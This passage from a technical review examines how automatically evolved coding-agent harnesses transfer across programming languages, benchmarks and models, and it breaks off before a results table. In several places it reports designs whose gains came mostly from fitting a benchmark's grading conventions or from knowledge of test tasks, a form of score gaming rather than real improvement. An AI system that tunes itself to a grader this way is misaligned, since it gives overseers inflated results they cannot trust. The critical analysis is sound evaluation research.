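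These designs therefore lost little of their gain when the language changed, as in the Python-only run of the Darwin Gödel Machine. It was harder to find a design that improved on the seed at all.

### Five languages with a search in each

VERSE did not run a search in Go or Java, so its retained share in those languages is unknown. Yang and colleagues could calculate the share for their own designs because they had evolved a separate one for each language. They ran each of the designs for C++, Go, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript, unchanged, on 50 unseen tasks in each of the other four languages. The tasks came from Multi-SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues in several languages, and the executor was DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

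The transferred design beat the seed in 18 of the 20 pairs and retained 63% of the native gain on average, or 79% excluding one extreme case. The native design was still better in 14 pairs. A team starting work in a new language could therefore reuse an existing design immediately, but would probably gain more from a new search later.

The 20 pairs involve only five evolved designs, so they are not 20 independent tests. With 50 tasks, the margin of error for a gain is more than 10 points, which makes a single result, such as the 150% that the C++ design retained on TypeScript, unreliable. But noise is unlikely to explain 18 gains in 20 pairs.

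How well a design transferred to other languages had little to do with how well designs from other languages transferred to its own. The JavaScript design retained 132% of the native gain on C++, 100% on Go and 90% on Java. But on JavaScript tasks, designs from the other languages retained only 20% on average, and none retained half. The C++ design transferred best, retaining 95% on average.

The most extreme case was the move from JavaScript to TypeScript, where the retained share was −230%, meaning that the transferred design lost more than twice as much as the native design gained. This is surprising at first, since TypeScript is JavaScript with type annotations added.

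Yang and colleagues trace the failure to a missing check. The JavaScript design includes an instruction to run the failing test before submitting, but none to check that the code compiles, because JavaScript needs no compilation. The omission does no harm in C++ and Java, where a project has to be built before its tests can run, so running the test also exposes code that does not compile. TypeScript test tools often remove the type annotations without checking them, so a test can pass on code that the compiler would reject, whereas the benchmark does check the types.

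This explains why the JavaScript design would fail to help, but not why it did worse than the seed, which has no compile check either. Perhaps the model stops once a test passes, before it finds the type error. A small native gain on TypeScript would also make the ratio look dramatic. Adding a type check to the JavaScript design and rerunning it would show how much the missing step matters.

### From Terminal-Bench to SWE-bench Verified

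A new benchmark can change both the programming language and what counts as a solution. Lin and colleagues took the design that AHE had evolved on Terminal-Bench 2 and ran it on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, again with GPT-5.4.

They compared it with two methods that had also learned from Terminal-Bench but can change only the text the model reads. ACE (Agentic Context Engineering) collects lessons in a written playbook. Training-Free GRPO is named after a training method, but it leaves the model's weights fixed and adds text that favours the tool sequences of successful attempts.

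| Design | Terminal-Bench 2 (source) | SWE-bench Verified | Tokens per attempt on SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 69.7% | 75.2% | 526,000 |
| ACE | 68.9% | 74.6% | 679,000 |
| Training-Free GRPO | 72.3% | 74.2% | 582,000 |
| AHE | 77.0% | 75.6% | 461,000 |

AHE's design solved 378 tasks and the seed solved 376. The margin of error is about 4 points, or 20 tasks, so these scores are no evidence that the design solves more issues. AHE's design solved four more tasks than the seed in Django and one more in Sphinx, but four fewer across scikit-learn, Astropy and the pydata project.

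The seed's high score on SWE-bench, which left less room for improvement, explains only part of the missing gain. On Terminal-Bench, AHE's gain equalled 24% of the tasks that the seed failed. The same share of failed tasks on SWE-bench would have been a gain of about 6 points, more than the margin of error allows. Some of the gain on Terminal-Bench must have been specific to that benchmark, or due to luck in selecting the best round.

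The comparison with the text-based methods is also weaker than it looks. Both scored lower than the seed on SWE-bench, but by only three and five tasks. ACE had no gain to transfer because it had not improved on the seed on Terminal-Bench, and Training-Free GRPO had gained only 2.6 points there. Lin and colleagues argue that lessons from one benchmark become a burden on another because the model has to read them at every call. The token counts fit this explanation, since ACE used 29% more tokens than the seed and Training-Free GRPO used 11% more.

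The better evidence for AHE's design is that it used 12% fewer tokens than the seed overall, and fewer in each of the seven projects with separate results. Roughly a quarter of the reduction comes from 22 Astropy tasks, where the average fell from 667,000 tokens to 277,000 and the design solved one task fewer. The averages also leave out attempts that ran out of time, so if AHE's design timed out more often on long tasks, its average would be too low.

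Switching from the seed to the transferred design would probably have lowered costs without noticeably changing the number of issues solved. That is useful, but it is only modest evidence for the claim that the design contains general engineering experience. SWE-bench Verified also consists of Python projects, and Lin and colleagues state that they did not test other programming languages.

### Between repositories and the command line

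*VERSE* reports results for transfer in both directions between SWE-rebench and Terminal-Bench, using the designs from its small executor. Ten designs evolved on SWE-rebench all scored lower than the seed on Terminal-Bench, solving 32.0% of the tasks on average, compared with 37.1% for the seed. Of ten designs evolved on Terminal-Bench, six beat the seed on SWE-rebench, and the average was 29.9%, compared with 28.7% for the seed.

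On unseen SWE-rebench tasks, the designs from the four original methods and from the same methods with VERSE's tools gained 0.6 to 4.0 points. The average loss of 5 points on Terminal-Bench goes beyond losing that small advantage, so something in the designs seems to have hurt performance there. However, all ten comparisons use the same seed score and the same 89 tasks, so bad luck could have affected them together.

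SWE-rebench grades the changes an agent makes to a repository, while Terminal-Bench checks the final state of the whole environment. A design can therefore have features that suit only one benchmark. For example, one of the ten designs gives the agent timed reminders to edit a file, which make sense for fixing a bug but are a distraction when configuring a server. One or two more rounds of search on Terminal-Bench brought most of the designs back to roughly the seed's level.

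Wu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *ModularRSI*, tried to prevent such losses through the way they searched. They divided Terminus-2, a hand-made command-line agent, into five modules:

- the main loop
- the use of tools
- the handling of command output
- the management of the conversation history
- the decision that a task is complete

A separate search improved each module, and a final round combined them. The optimiser compared successful and failed attempts at the same task to find out what to change. It prioritised problems that appeared in many tasks and checked each edit for rules that would fit only a few tasks.

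They also kept the benchmarks out of the search. Human annotators collected material from public sources such as GitHub and Kaggle and built 2,000 new tasks. They used the benchmarks' broad categories as a guide, but none of the benchmark tasks. One search used 120 command-line tasks and another used 120 repository tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then ran both designs on both benchmarks, with these average success rates:

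| Tasks used in the search | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (Terminus-2) | 73.4% | 47.6% |
| Command line | 75.8% | 52.4% |
| Repositories | 76.4% | 49.4% |

If the design from similar tasks counts as the native one, the command-line design kept most of the gain on SWE-bench:

transferred gain = 75.8 − 73.4 = 2.4 points

native gain = 76.4 − 73.4 = 3.0 points

retained share = 2.4 ÷ 3.0 = 80%

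The repository design gained 1.9 points on Terminal-Bench, 38% of the 4.9 points gained by the native command-line design. The seed succeeded in 127 of 267 attempts, the repository design in 132 and the command-line design in 140. The share of tasks solved in all three attempts rose from 30.3% to 36.0% with the command-line design but stayed at 30.3% with the repository design.

None of the four gains clearly exceeds its margin of error. Wu and colleagues conclude that their search finds reusable improvements, and it is encouraging that all four results point in the same direction, but confirming gains of this size would take larger tests or repeated searches. The command-line design also gained 2 to 3 points on Terminal-Bench with two other models, GLM-5.2 and MiniMax-2.5.

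Both experiments suggest that designs transfer more easily from command-line tasks to repository tasks than the reverse. Command-line work is more varied and includes editing and testing code, so a search on it may favour features that also help with software issues. A search on repository tasks does little to select for features useful in other work. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents showed a similar imbalance between SWE-bench and Polyglot.

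It is less clear why the repository design in ModularRSI gained slightly on Terminal-Bench when all ten designs in VERSE lost points. One possible reason is that it started from an agent made for command-line work. Another is that a model reads each new task and activates only the functions that seem relevant. Removing this step and the merging of similar functions cut the command-line design's gain on Terminal-Bench from 4.9 points to 2.2. Nobody has measured the effect of removing them from the repository design, where it would matter most for transfer.

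Wu and colleagues also ran AHE and Meta-Harness on their 120 command-line tasks, with the same seed, model and budget. The designs they found gained 2.2 points (AHE) and 1.9 points (Meta-Harness) on Terminal-Bench. AHE had originally gained 7.3 points when it searched on Terminal-Bench. The two AHE experiments differ in model and seed, but the smaller gain fits the suspicion that the original design benefited from knowledge of the test tasks. The results may also suggest that the modular search is better, but it succeeded on seven more of 267 attempts than AHE did, and its own developers ran the comparison.

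### New datasets in text classification

The tests outside coding used a simpler kind of agent, which stores some of the labelled examples it receives and chooses which to show the model when a new text needs a label. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) evolved such a design on three datasets, where the task is to predict a diagnosis from described symptoms, the criminal charges in a legal case, or the starting materials of a chemical reaction. The evolved design averaged 48.6% on unseen questions from these datasets, compared with 40.9% for ACE, the best hand-made design. More than two thirds of this lead came from the legal cases, and on chemistry the evolved design was 2 points behind ACE.

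Lee and colleagues' design scored highest on six of the nine datasets that the search had not used. That is a good result for a frozen design, but the number of wins does not show how large the leads were.

Kim and colleagues used Meta-Harness to evolve a new design on the same three source datasets, with the smaller GPT-OSS-20B as the executor. They tested it on FiNER (classifying numbers in financial reports), GoEmotions (classifying emotions in comments) and Banking77 (classifying bank customers' requests). They kept the code frozen but gave both the seed and the evolved design 200 labelled examples from each new dataset, so neither had to rely on examples from law or chemistry. The test therefore measured whether the procedure for using examples carried over.

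The evolved design had a small lead in single attempts on two of the three datasets, a similar proportion to the six of nine. With repeated attempts, it fell behind on all three. The table gives its difference from the seed in percentage points:

| Dataset | Possible labels | pass@4 | pass@8 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiNER | 12 | −2.7 | −3.3 | −6.0 |
| GoEmotions | 28 | −3.9 | −5.2 | −8.0 |
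| Banking77 | 77 | −10.4 | −11.0 | −11.3 |

At pass@64, the losses are 6 of 100 questions on FiNER, 12 of 150 on GoEmotions and 17 of 150 on Banking77. Only the Banking77 loss is clearly too large to be due to chance. It also reaches almost its full size within four attempts, which suggests that the design gets certain questions wrong every time.

Kim and colleagues found a likely cause in the code. The evolved design chooses one of three prompt templates by looking at the labels in the examples:

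1. If the labels are longer than 40 characters on average, it uses a template built around reference examples.
2. If there are at least 30 different labels and they are shorter than that, it uses a template with a catalogue of the labels.
3. In all other cases, it uses a plain classification template.

These rules appear to separate the three source datasets, even though they look general. Chemical formulas make long labels, the legal dataset has 215 possible charges, and the medical one has only 22 diagnoses. The catalogue template lets the model give more than one label, separated by semicolons, because a legal case can involve several charges.

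Banking77 has many short labels, so the design treats it like the legal dataset. But each of its questions has only one correct label. One customer wrote, "I need a new card and I live in the United States." The model answered with two labels, one for ordering a physical card and one for country support. Only country support was correct, so the extra label made the answer count as wrong.

The rule worked during the search because every source task with many labels also allowed several labels per answer, so those tasks could not have exposed the mistake. One more dataset, with many labels but only one allowed per answer, might have exposed it. A user could also avoid the problem by telling the design how many labels an answer may have.

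Kim and colleagues attribute the losses on the new datasets in general to this, but it cannot explain those on FiNER and GoEmotions, which have too few labels to trigger the catalogue template. The losses on these two datasets grow with the number of attempts, so a lack of variety between attempts is a more likely cause. The model ran at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from its answers, so attempts differed mainly in the examples it saw. The seed design draws new random examples for every question and attempt. The evolved design looks for relevant examples, which are probably similar each time, so it tends to repeat its answers, right or wrong. This matters little to a user who needs one answer per question, whereas the Banking77 error would hurt results from the first attempt.

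## Which parts of a design carry over, and why?

A design carries over when the problem it solves also occurs with the new model and the new tasks. In the best-documented case, an editing tool found in a search with one model helped another model avoid a recurring shell error. In the largest study of what evolved designs contain, most of the tasks that went from failing to passing had failed after agents edited test files, a mistake that causes failure mainly because of how the benchmark grades solutions. No published experiment has transferred code and prompts separately, so there isn't enough evidence to conclude that code transfers and prompts don't.

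### Four kinds of content

A search keeps whatever raises the score on its source tasks with its source model. The changes it keeps can be of four kinds, which should behave differently after a move:

| Content | Example | New model, same tasks | Same model, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair to a tool or the environment | An editing tool that changes one line instead of a whole file | Helps if the model runs into the fault | Helps if the tasks need the same tool |
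| Compensation for a model's habit | A reminder to run the tests before finishing | Helps if the new model has the same habit | Helps if the habit does damage there too |
| Convention of one benchmark | A ban on editing test files | Helps if the new model would break the rule | No help, possibly harm |
| Resource limit | A warning after a fixed number of steps | Depends on the model's speed and price | Depends on how long the tasks take |

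General repairs and benchmark conventions should both help a new model on the old tasks, so testing a design that way cannot tell them apart, but testing it on a new benchmark can. AHE's design gained 5 to 10 points with three other models on Terminal-Bench, where it had evolved, but only 0.4 points on SWE-bench Verified. The scores are too noisy for a firm conclusion, but this is the pattern to expect if the gains came from conventions and knowledge of particular tasks, since a general repair should have helped on both benchmarks.

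Code that looks general can also contain conventions from the source tasks. One text-classification design gave Banking77 questions two labels because its source tasks with many labels had allowed several answers.

Resource limits can shape a design even if it never mentions them. In the searches by Yang and colleagues, each attempt could take at most 80 steps and cost at most $1.50, and 11.5% of the failures they diagnosed had reached a limit. One of their designs for Go tells the model to search for the relevant symbol and read only the lines around it. The C++ design for the same model has no such advice, and Yang and colleagues think this is because attempts in Go ran out of budget more often. With a more generous limit, the advice would still save money, but it could keep a model from reading code it needs.

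### The editing tool that helped Qwen

*VERSE* offers a close look at two designs that seemed equally good until the model changed. Both came from searches with the same small model and the same testing tools. In one search the optimiser stayed fixed, and in the other it could also revise its own prompts and tools. The table gives the percentage of 108 unseen SWE-rebench tasks that each design solved:

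| Design | Small model (source) | Qwen3-Coder-480B | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 28.7 | 13.9 | 28.1 |
| From the fixed optimiser | 32.4 | 21.0 | 29.0 |
| From the self-revising optimiser | 33.0 | 12.7 | 28.7 |

The design from the fixed optimiser consists of a very short prompt and 18 kilobytes of code. The code adds the editing tool, fixes for two common environment errors, and increasingly insistent reminders to edit a source file and run the tests.

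With the seed, Qwen wrote all its changes through the shell using heredocs, which pass a block of text to a command. Code contains many quotation marks and other characters that can have a special meaning in the shell, so a small mistake can garble the text or make the command fail. The editing tool receives the new code as a separate argument, which the shell never interprets.

Qwen failed eight tasks with the seed design that it solved with the transferred one. In all eight, the attempt with the seed failed on a quoting error before the change reached the file. With the transferred design, Qwen used the editing tool in all 108 attempts, and the edits in those eight tasks went through. Eight tasks are 7.4 percentage points, so they account for practically the whole gain of 7.1 points.

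This is more direct evidence than most transfer tests provide, because it comes from the attempts themselves as well as the scores. The repair was less useful to DeepSeek V3.2, which gained only 0.9 points from the same design, about one task. With the seed, DeepSeek had already solved twice as many tasks as Qwen, so it probably made fewer shell errors and needed the tool less.

*VERSE* attributes the failure of the other design to behavioural fixes that suited only the small model. This explanation has less evidence than the one for the successful design, because there is no similar comparison of attempts. The loss of 1.2 points with Qwen is about one task, so the design may have had no effect. The successful design also corrects the model's behaviour, through its reminders, so it is not purely a repair. Giving Qwen the seed with only the editing tool added would show whether the reminders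 contributed anything.

Better editing tools appear in other designs that transferred. The Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench agent, which also improved performance with two other models, had switched from overwriting whole files to replacing strings.

### Tracing gains to particular mistakes

To determine what an evolved design contains, Yang and colleagues ran the same search 24 times, once for each combination of eight programming languages and three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash). In each search, one model served as both optimiser and executor. It could edit the prompt, the tools, a memory of lessons, and hooks (code that runs at fixed points between the model's turns). The memory held at most 12 short lessons, and the search rejected any lesson that named a particular task or repository.

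After each failed attempt, a program assigned a cause by fixed rules. For example, it checked whether the attempt had reached a limit, whether the agent's edit to a test file had prevented all tests from running, and whether the project had ever been built. If nothing else applied, it recorded the cause as a wrong fix. The optimiser used these labels and a written diagnosis to propose an edit, and had to name the tasks the edit should fix or might break.

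In the C++ search with Haiku, for example, the seed solved 2 of the 20 search tasks. In 16 of the 18 failures, Haiku had repaired the bug but had also added its own tests to existing test files. The benchmark's grader applies hidden test changes on top of the agent's work. If the agent has changed the same file, the changes conflict, no tests run, and a correct repair counts as a failure.

The optimiser therefore wrote a rule against modifying test files, and the score rose to 62.5%. In the next round it added a hook that looks for signs that the model is about to submit without having run a test and reminds it to run one. The score rose to 72.5%. The final design solved 87.1% of unseen tasks, compared with 12.9% for the seed. However, the record of the first edit lists only one of the predicted fixes as confirmed and four as missed, which is hard to reconcile with a rise equal to about ten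 tasks.

To find out where the gains came from across all 24 searches, Yang and colleagues collected the unseen tasks that the evolved design solved more reliably than the seed. There were 256 of these recovered tasks. They then checked what the agent had done wrong with the seed:

| Executor | Average gain in seven languages | Gain in Python | Recovered tasks | Edited a test file | Broke the build in another way | Neither |
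|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +55.4 | −1.8 | 142 | 94% | 1% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +22.8 | −7.1 | 81 | 81% | 10% | 9% |
| GPT-5-mini | +1.5 | 0.0 | 33 | 21% | 27% | 52% |

Of the recovered tasks, 88% showed one of the two mistakes. Yang and colleagues call these "recoverable execution defects", meaning that the model could have solved the task if a simple rule had stopped it from taking a wrong step. They think the evolved design compensates for such mistakes but does not enable the model to make repairs it could not make before.

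The results for GPT-5-mini fit this account. It seldom edited test files, and the designs from its searches contain no rule against doing so. Its remaining failures were mostly failures to find the faulty code or to fix it correctly. It was also the weakest of the three models when all used the same hand-made agent, so strength doesn't explain its small gain. Python had the lowest share of attempts with a detected mistake among the eight languages, at 5.6%, and no model gained there.

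Across the 24 searches, the seed's rate of these mistakes correlated with the gain at 0.81. Part of this correlation is automatic, because a low-scoring seed has both more failures that could show a mistake and more room to improve. Within single models, the correlation was 0.85 for Haiku, 0.54 for DeepSeek and 0.12 for GPT-5-mini. A detected mistake does not always cause the failure, because an agent that edits a test file may also get the repair wrong.

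### Mistakes that only the grader punishes

Of the recovered tasks, 81% involved edited test files. Adding a test along with a bug fix is normally good practice, but it causes failure here because of how the benchmark applies its hidden tests. The word "compensation" may therefore overstate how much the designs correct weaknesses of the models. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the gains partly reflects how the designs adapted to the grading.

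Most of the gain therefore seems to depend on both Haiku's habit of adding tests and the benchmark's convention of penalizing them. A model without the habit, such as GPT-5-mini, gains little from the rule, and an ordinary software project without the convention would not need it. The rule might even do harm in such a project, since the C++ design also includes an instruction not to add any new test cases. Yang and colleagues moved designs only between languages within one benchmark, where the convention stayed the same. This may be one reason 18 of the 20 moves produced a gain.

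They did not move any designs between models. Their account predicts that Haiku's design would help DeepSeek considerably and GPT-5-mini hardly at all. Running the design on both would be a good test of that account.

They also argue that the main mistake differs from language to language, so no single rule explains the gains. According to their figures, code that does not compile accounts for 70% of the detected mistakes in C++, and edited test files for at most 10%. This is hard to reconcile with the C++ search with Haiku, where edited test files caused 16 of 18 failures. One possible reason is that their detector for broken builds also flags builds broken by an edited test file, so it can count an edited test file as code that does not compile.

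### General rules and local commands

The designs for different languages overlap much more in their general advice than in their specific terms. Both the C++ and the Go design include a rule to check that the code compiles, but the C++ rule names `make` and the Go rule names `go build`. Yang and colleagues labelled each rule with its general idea and with any specific command, path or file name it contained. They measured the overlap between two designs as the number of shared labels divided by the total number of distinct labels across the two. For Haiku, the average overlap was 0.55 for ideas and 0.12 for specific terms. Between 20% and 40% of the rules in each design named something specific to the language.

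To test whether the general part was enough, they had a model condense the memories from all languages into ten rules without any commands or paths. Examples are to keep changes small, to start from the failing test's output, and to compile before submitting. They gave these rules to DeepSeek and compared the retained share with that of complete designs from other languages:

| Target language | Ten general rules | Average of four designs from other languages |
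|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 113% | 20% |
| Go | 108% | 84% |
| Java | 68% | 74% |
| C++ | 65% | 90% |
| TypeScript | 48% | 48% |

In JavaScript and Go, ten sentences of general advice did as well as a design evolved for the language. In the other three languages, the advice achieved only about half to two-thirds of the evolved design's gain. Yang and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the lack of language-specific commands and conventions, and note that it is similar in size to the language-specific share of the evolved designs' text.

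The similarity could be a coincidence. The ten rules are only a memory, while the native designs can also have a longer prompt and hooks. Some of the gain may therefore be missing because there is no hook to prompt the agent at the right moment, not because the rules lack command names. The rules also drew on lessons from the target languages, so the test does not show how well they would work in a language that no search had covered.

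The scores also cast doubt on the explanation for the worst transfer, from JavaScript to TypeScript. On TypeScript, the seed solved 44.2% and the native design 63.5%, so the native gain of 19.3 points was not small. The retained share of −230% then gives the transferred design's score:

44.2 − 2.3 × 19.3 ≈ 0

The JavaScript design apparently solved no TypeScript tasks, which suggests that something in it spoiled every submission, perhaps a command or file rule that works only in JavaScript projects. If so, deleting one line might restore much of the score. The missing type check cannot explain the failure, since the seed lacks one too.

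### What this search did not learn

Two further experiments by Yang and colleagues show that their search was good at writing familiar advice but poor at discovering facts about an environment. In one, they planted an obstacle that made the failing test stop with an error message containing the remedy. The search again added general advice about checking one's work to the design, but it never added the remedy. The score on unseen tasks fell slightly, from 76.1% to 71.7%.

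The search also wrote almost no tools. When Yang and colleagues supplied one for finding duplicated code, the evolved design scored 1.8 points lower than the seed, while a search without the tool gained 11.1 points. They report that the tool took up steps and attention that the model would otherwise have used to follow the rules.

VERSE's search, by contrast, produced the editing tool that helped Qwen. So a design's contents depend on the search as well as on the model and the tasks. A search that mostly produces advice provides little evidence about whether tools transfer.

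### AHE's parts, one at a time

Lin and colleagues tested the parts of AHE's design separately. They added one part at a time to the seed and ran each version with GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench 2. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved:

| Design | All 89 tasks | 55 medium tasks | 30 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 69.7 | 78.2 | 51.7 |
| Seed with evolved memory | 75.3 | 83.6 | 63.3 |
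| Seed with evolved tools | 73.0 | 87.3 | 46.7 |
| Seed with evolved middleware | 71.9 | 81.8 | 50.0 |
| Seed with evolved system prompt | 67.4 | 78.2 | 46.7 |
| Complete evolved design | 77.0 | 88.2 | 53.3 |

The design has 12 lessons in its memory and a final check in its middleware. It also has a system prompt with 79 lines of general working rules and a shell tool of 1,364 lines of code. Besides running commands, the tool shows the model relevant hints from files near the command it is running.

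Lin and colleagues conclude that factual structure in the design transfers across tasks and models, while strategy written as prose does not. But their experiment used the same model and the same 89 tasks as the search, so it can show which parts helped there but not whether they transfer. The memory helped most, yet it could well be the least portable part, since some of its lessons seem to come from single tasks. Running the same four versions on SWE-bench Verified, or with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, would test the conclusion directly.

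The memory also doesn't fit a division between prose and structure, because it is text that the model reads, like the system prompt. If anything, the results suggest that specific lessons helped more than general rules, at least on the tasks the lessons came from.

Chance could explain all of these differences. The system prompt scored 2.3 points lower (two tasks) and the memory 5.6 points higher (five tasks), but the margin of error is about 10 points. Testing the prompt alone also put it at a disadvantage because, as Lin and colleagues note, following its rules depends on the other three parts. Removing it from the complete design would be a fairer test of its contribution.

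The parts also overlap. The separate gains from memory, tools and middleware add up to 11.1 points, but the complete design gained only 7.3. Lin and colleagues attribute this to repeated checking, because the memory, the middleware and the prompt all lead the model to verify its work before finishing. On long tasks, the extra checks use up steps. Transferring only some of the parts could therefore work better than transferring the whole design, especially to a slower model.

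### Do prompts travel worse than code?

There is reason to expect tools to carry over better than instructions, because a tool works the same way for every model that calls it correctly, while the effect of an instruction depends on how the model interprets it. But the ten general rules in Yang and colleagues' experiment were pure text, and the same rules kept about half to all of the native gain in each of the five languages in the table, although they drew on lessons from those languages. Experiments with optimised prompts give mixed results, as do those with complete designs.

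*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) is one of the best-known prompt optimisers. It keeps a pool of prompts and favours those that score best on at least one task, even if their average score is lower. It runs the chosen prompt on a few tasks, and a language model reads the logs and feedback and rewrites the prompt. If the new version does better on those tasks, it joins the pool.

In one example, a system answers questions by searching for documents twice, and the seed prompt for the second search is a single line. The optimised prompt adds that the first search usually covers only part of the question, and that the second should look for what is missing instead of rephrasing the question. For instance, if the first document gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the next query should name the region. This is knowledge about the task, so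 it should help other models doing the same task but be of little use for a different one.

Prompts that spell out a procedure have helped a model other than the one they were developed with. For example, *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) describes prompts developed with Gemini Flash for a task that involves closing brackets in the right order. They raised the larger Gemini Pro's score from 72.5% to 80%, but both models belong to the same family, and Flash itself reached 91% with its prompts.

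Prompts transfer less well when they respond to one model's errors. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested 11 models on a dataset that requires judging whether a statement follows from a text. Each model received the prompts optimised for the other ten. On average, accuracy fell by 1.4 points compared with the model's usual prompt, and most transfers made no difference or reduced accuracy. The paper's explanation is that a remedy for one model's failures does not generally suit another's. The distinction between task knowledge and compensation for a model's habits would predict this result.

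*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) took a chess-puzzle prompt from each of seven models and tested it unchanged on seven other models. Accuracy rose in 31 of the 49 cases and fell in 16. The prompt from Jev 1.13 helped all seven others, including the stronger DeepSeek V4 Pro, by 0.2 to 3.1 points. The prompt from Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite produced the largest gain on its own model but lowered the scores of five of the seven others. As with the two designs in VERSE, the gain on the source model was a poor predictor of the gain on other models.

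Some of the pessimism about prompts comes from comparing a reused prompt with one optimised for the new model. *PromptBridge* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) finds that the reused prompt often does much worse, and calls this "model drifting". Its method learns from pairs of optimised prompts how to convert a prompt for one model into a prompt for another. But a reused prompt can do worse than one optimised for the new model and still be much better than no optimisation. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) moved prompts for more varied creative writing from Llama and Mistral models to a small Qwen model. They kept 64% to 67% of the diversity gain from prompts optimised for Qwen, and 79% to 83% of the novelty gain.

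How similar the models are probably matters too. In *S2LPP*, Cheng, Li and colleagues found that models of different sizes tended to prefer the same prompts for answering questions, consistently enough that a small model could choose prompts for a large one. By contrast, *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models agreed only weakly on which prompts were best, and one in which the best templates did not transfer even within a model family.

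Parts of a prompt can also differ in how well they transfer. *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* reports that in a large data-labelling job, instructions about the meaning of a task carried over reliably, while rules for output format and provider-specific formatting needed changes. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), sets of examples that had been shortened for one of six models usually also worked with the others, although one set from a Qwen model worked with none of them.

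### When the same instruction helps one task and hurts another

A prompt can also fail because the task has changed. In *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, Gong and Wen (2026) looked for kinds of edits that help on some tasks and hurt on others. Their main analysis compares 2,095 pairs of successive prompts from the optimiser DSPy. They classified what each edit added and adjusted for differences such as the length of the earlier prompt.

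Four associations between prompt content and performance remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Adding instructions such as "make sure to" was associated with a 10.3-point drop in accuracy on mathematics, and asking for brevity or simplicity with an 8.3-point drop on logic problems. On tasks that require a sequence of steps, redundant information was associated with a 6.0-point drop, and telling the model to monitor its own reasoning with a 6.2-point gain.

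These are only associations, because the optimiser chose the edits and often made several at once. It may add more instructions when a prompt is already doing badly. The models also started at an average of 97% on the mathematics tasks, so edits there could lower scores far more than they could raise them, and most of the drop came from one of the two datasets. The result for redundant information is also doubtful. Gong and Wen use word count as a second measure of redundancy, but longer prompts were associated with a gain of 9.7 points on the same kind of task.

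Gong and Wen did not transfer finished prompts to new models or tasks, so their study does not show whether prompts transfer worse than tools. It does give a reason to be careful with advice that sounds general. An instruction to "make sure to" explain every step may suit only some kinds of task, even though it names no benchmark, model or command and a search for benchmark-specific wording would miss it.

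## How much of a transferred gain comes from the design itself?

Part of a transferred gain can come from a weak starting design, extra attempts at each task, or luck. Each requires a separate comparison, and none of the transfer tests described so far includes all three. On Terminal-Bench, simply retrying tasks did at least as well on average as spending the same budget on a search for a better design. Where researchers have checked, evolved designs mostly raised the success rate on tasks that the base model could already solve occasionally. Some designs also let the model solve new tasks, in one case by leading it to a document it had never found before.

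### Weak seeds

If the seed agent has an obvious handicap, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine's whole-file editor, almost any competent design will beat it, whatever the base model. The evolved design must therefore also beat good hand-made designs on the target to show that the gain comes from the design itself.

A seed can also be weak for one model and adequate for another. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, used ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. They let an agent rewrite its own design while it played, and compared it with two fixed designs. One was the model maker's general coding agent (Codex or Claude Code). The other was VISTA, a hand-made agent for visual games, with its memory switched off. The scores reward finishing levels in few actions:

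| Base model | General coding agent | VISTA without memory | Self-rewritten design |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 4.6 | 21.1 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.3 | 43.3 | 77.5 |

With GPT-5.6 Terra, the gain is 33.6 points over Codex but only 17.1 over VISTA. With Opus 4.8, the gain is about the same over either baseline. Transfer tests therefore need a hand-made baseline for each new model, not just the source model.

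Gains tend to be less certain when a search starts from an agent that people already use. *Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures* (2026) reports seven designs evolved from three existing agents for simulated buildings. On new episodes, the three designs based on one agent gained 5.0 to 6.6 points. Of the other four, three gained 0.3 to 4.0 points, which chance could explain, and the fourth lost 9.0 points.

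### Extra attempts

A design that attempts each task several times and picks the best result will help almost any model that sometimes succeeds. The Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench agent works this way, with up to three candidate solutions per task. Suppose the seed solves a share p of the tasks in one attempt. Three independent attempts, followed by a perfect choice among them, would then solve at most

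1 − (1 − p)³

of the tasks. The seed would reach this ceiling only if every task were equally hard. In practice some tasks are hopeless and the choice is imperfect, so retries would achieve less. Applied to the published scores, the formula gives:

| Executor and benchmark | Seed | Ceiling for three attempts | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, SWE-bench (source) | 20.0 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
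| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, SWE-bench | 19.0 | 46.9 | 59.5 |
| o3-mini, SWE-bench | 23.0 | 54.3 | 33.0 |
| o3-mini, Polyglot | 14.2 | 36.8 | 28.9 |

With o3-mini, retries could in principle account for the whole transferred gain on both benchmarks. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved agent scored 12.6 points above the ceiling for retries, so something else, such as the better editing tool, must have contributed. The agent can also restart after an empty solution, which would raise the ceiling somewhat. Running the seed agent three times with the evolved agent's selection step would show how much the retries add.

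Wang and colleagues made a comparison of this kind for AHE. They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, which repairs 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks, and three models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. Every method started from AHE's shell-only seed and had five attempts per task:

- **Parallel sampling** makes five separate attempts and picks one.
- **Sequential refinement** gives each new attempt a summary of the previous one.
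- **Harness evolution** is AHE itself, which improves one shared design over five rounds.
- **Harness scaling** rewrites the design separately for each task after every attempt.

In one version of the experiment, the methods had no access to the benchmark's tests, so the model had to judge its own work. In the other, they could see whether each attempt had passed. The table gives average percentages for the three models:

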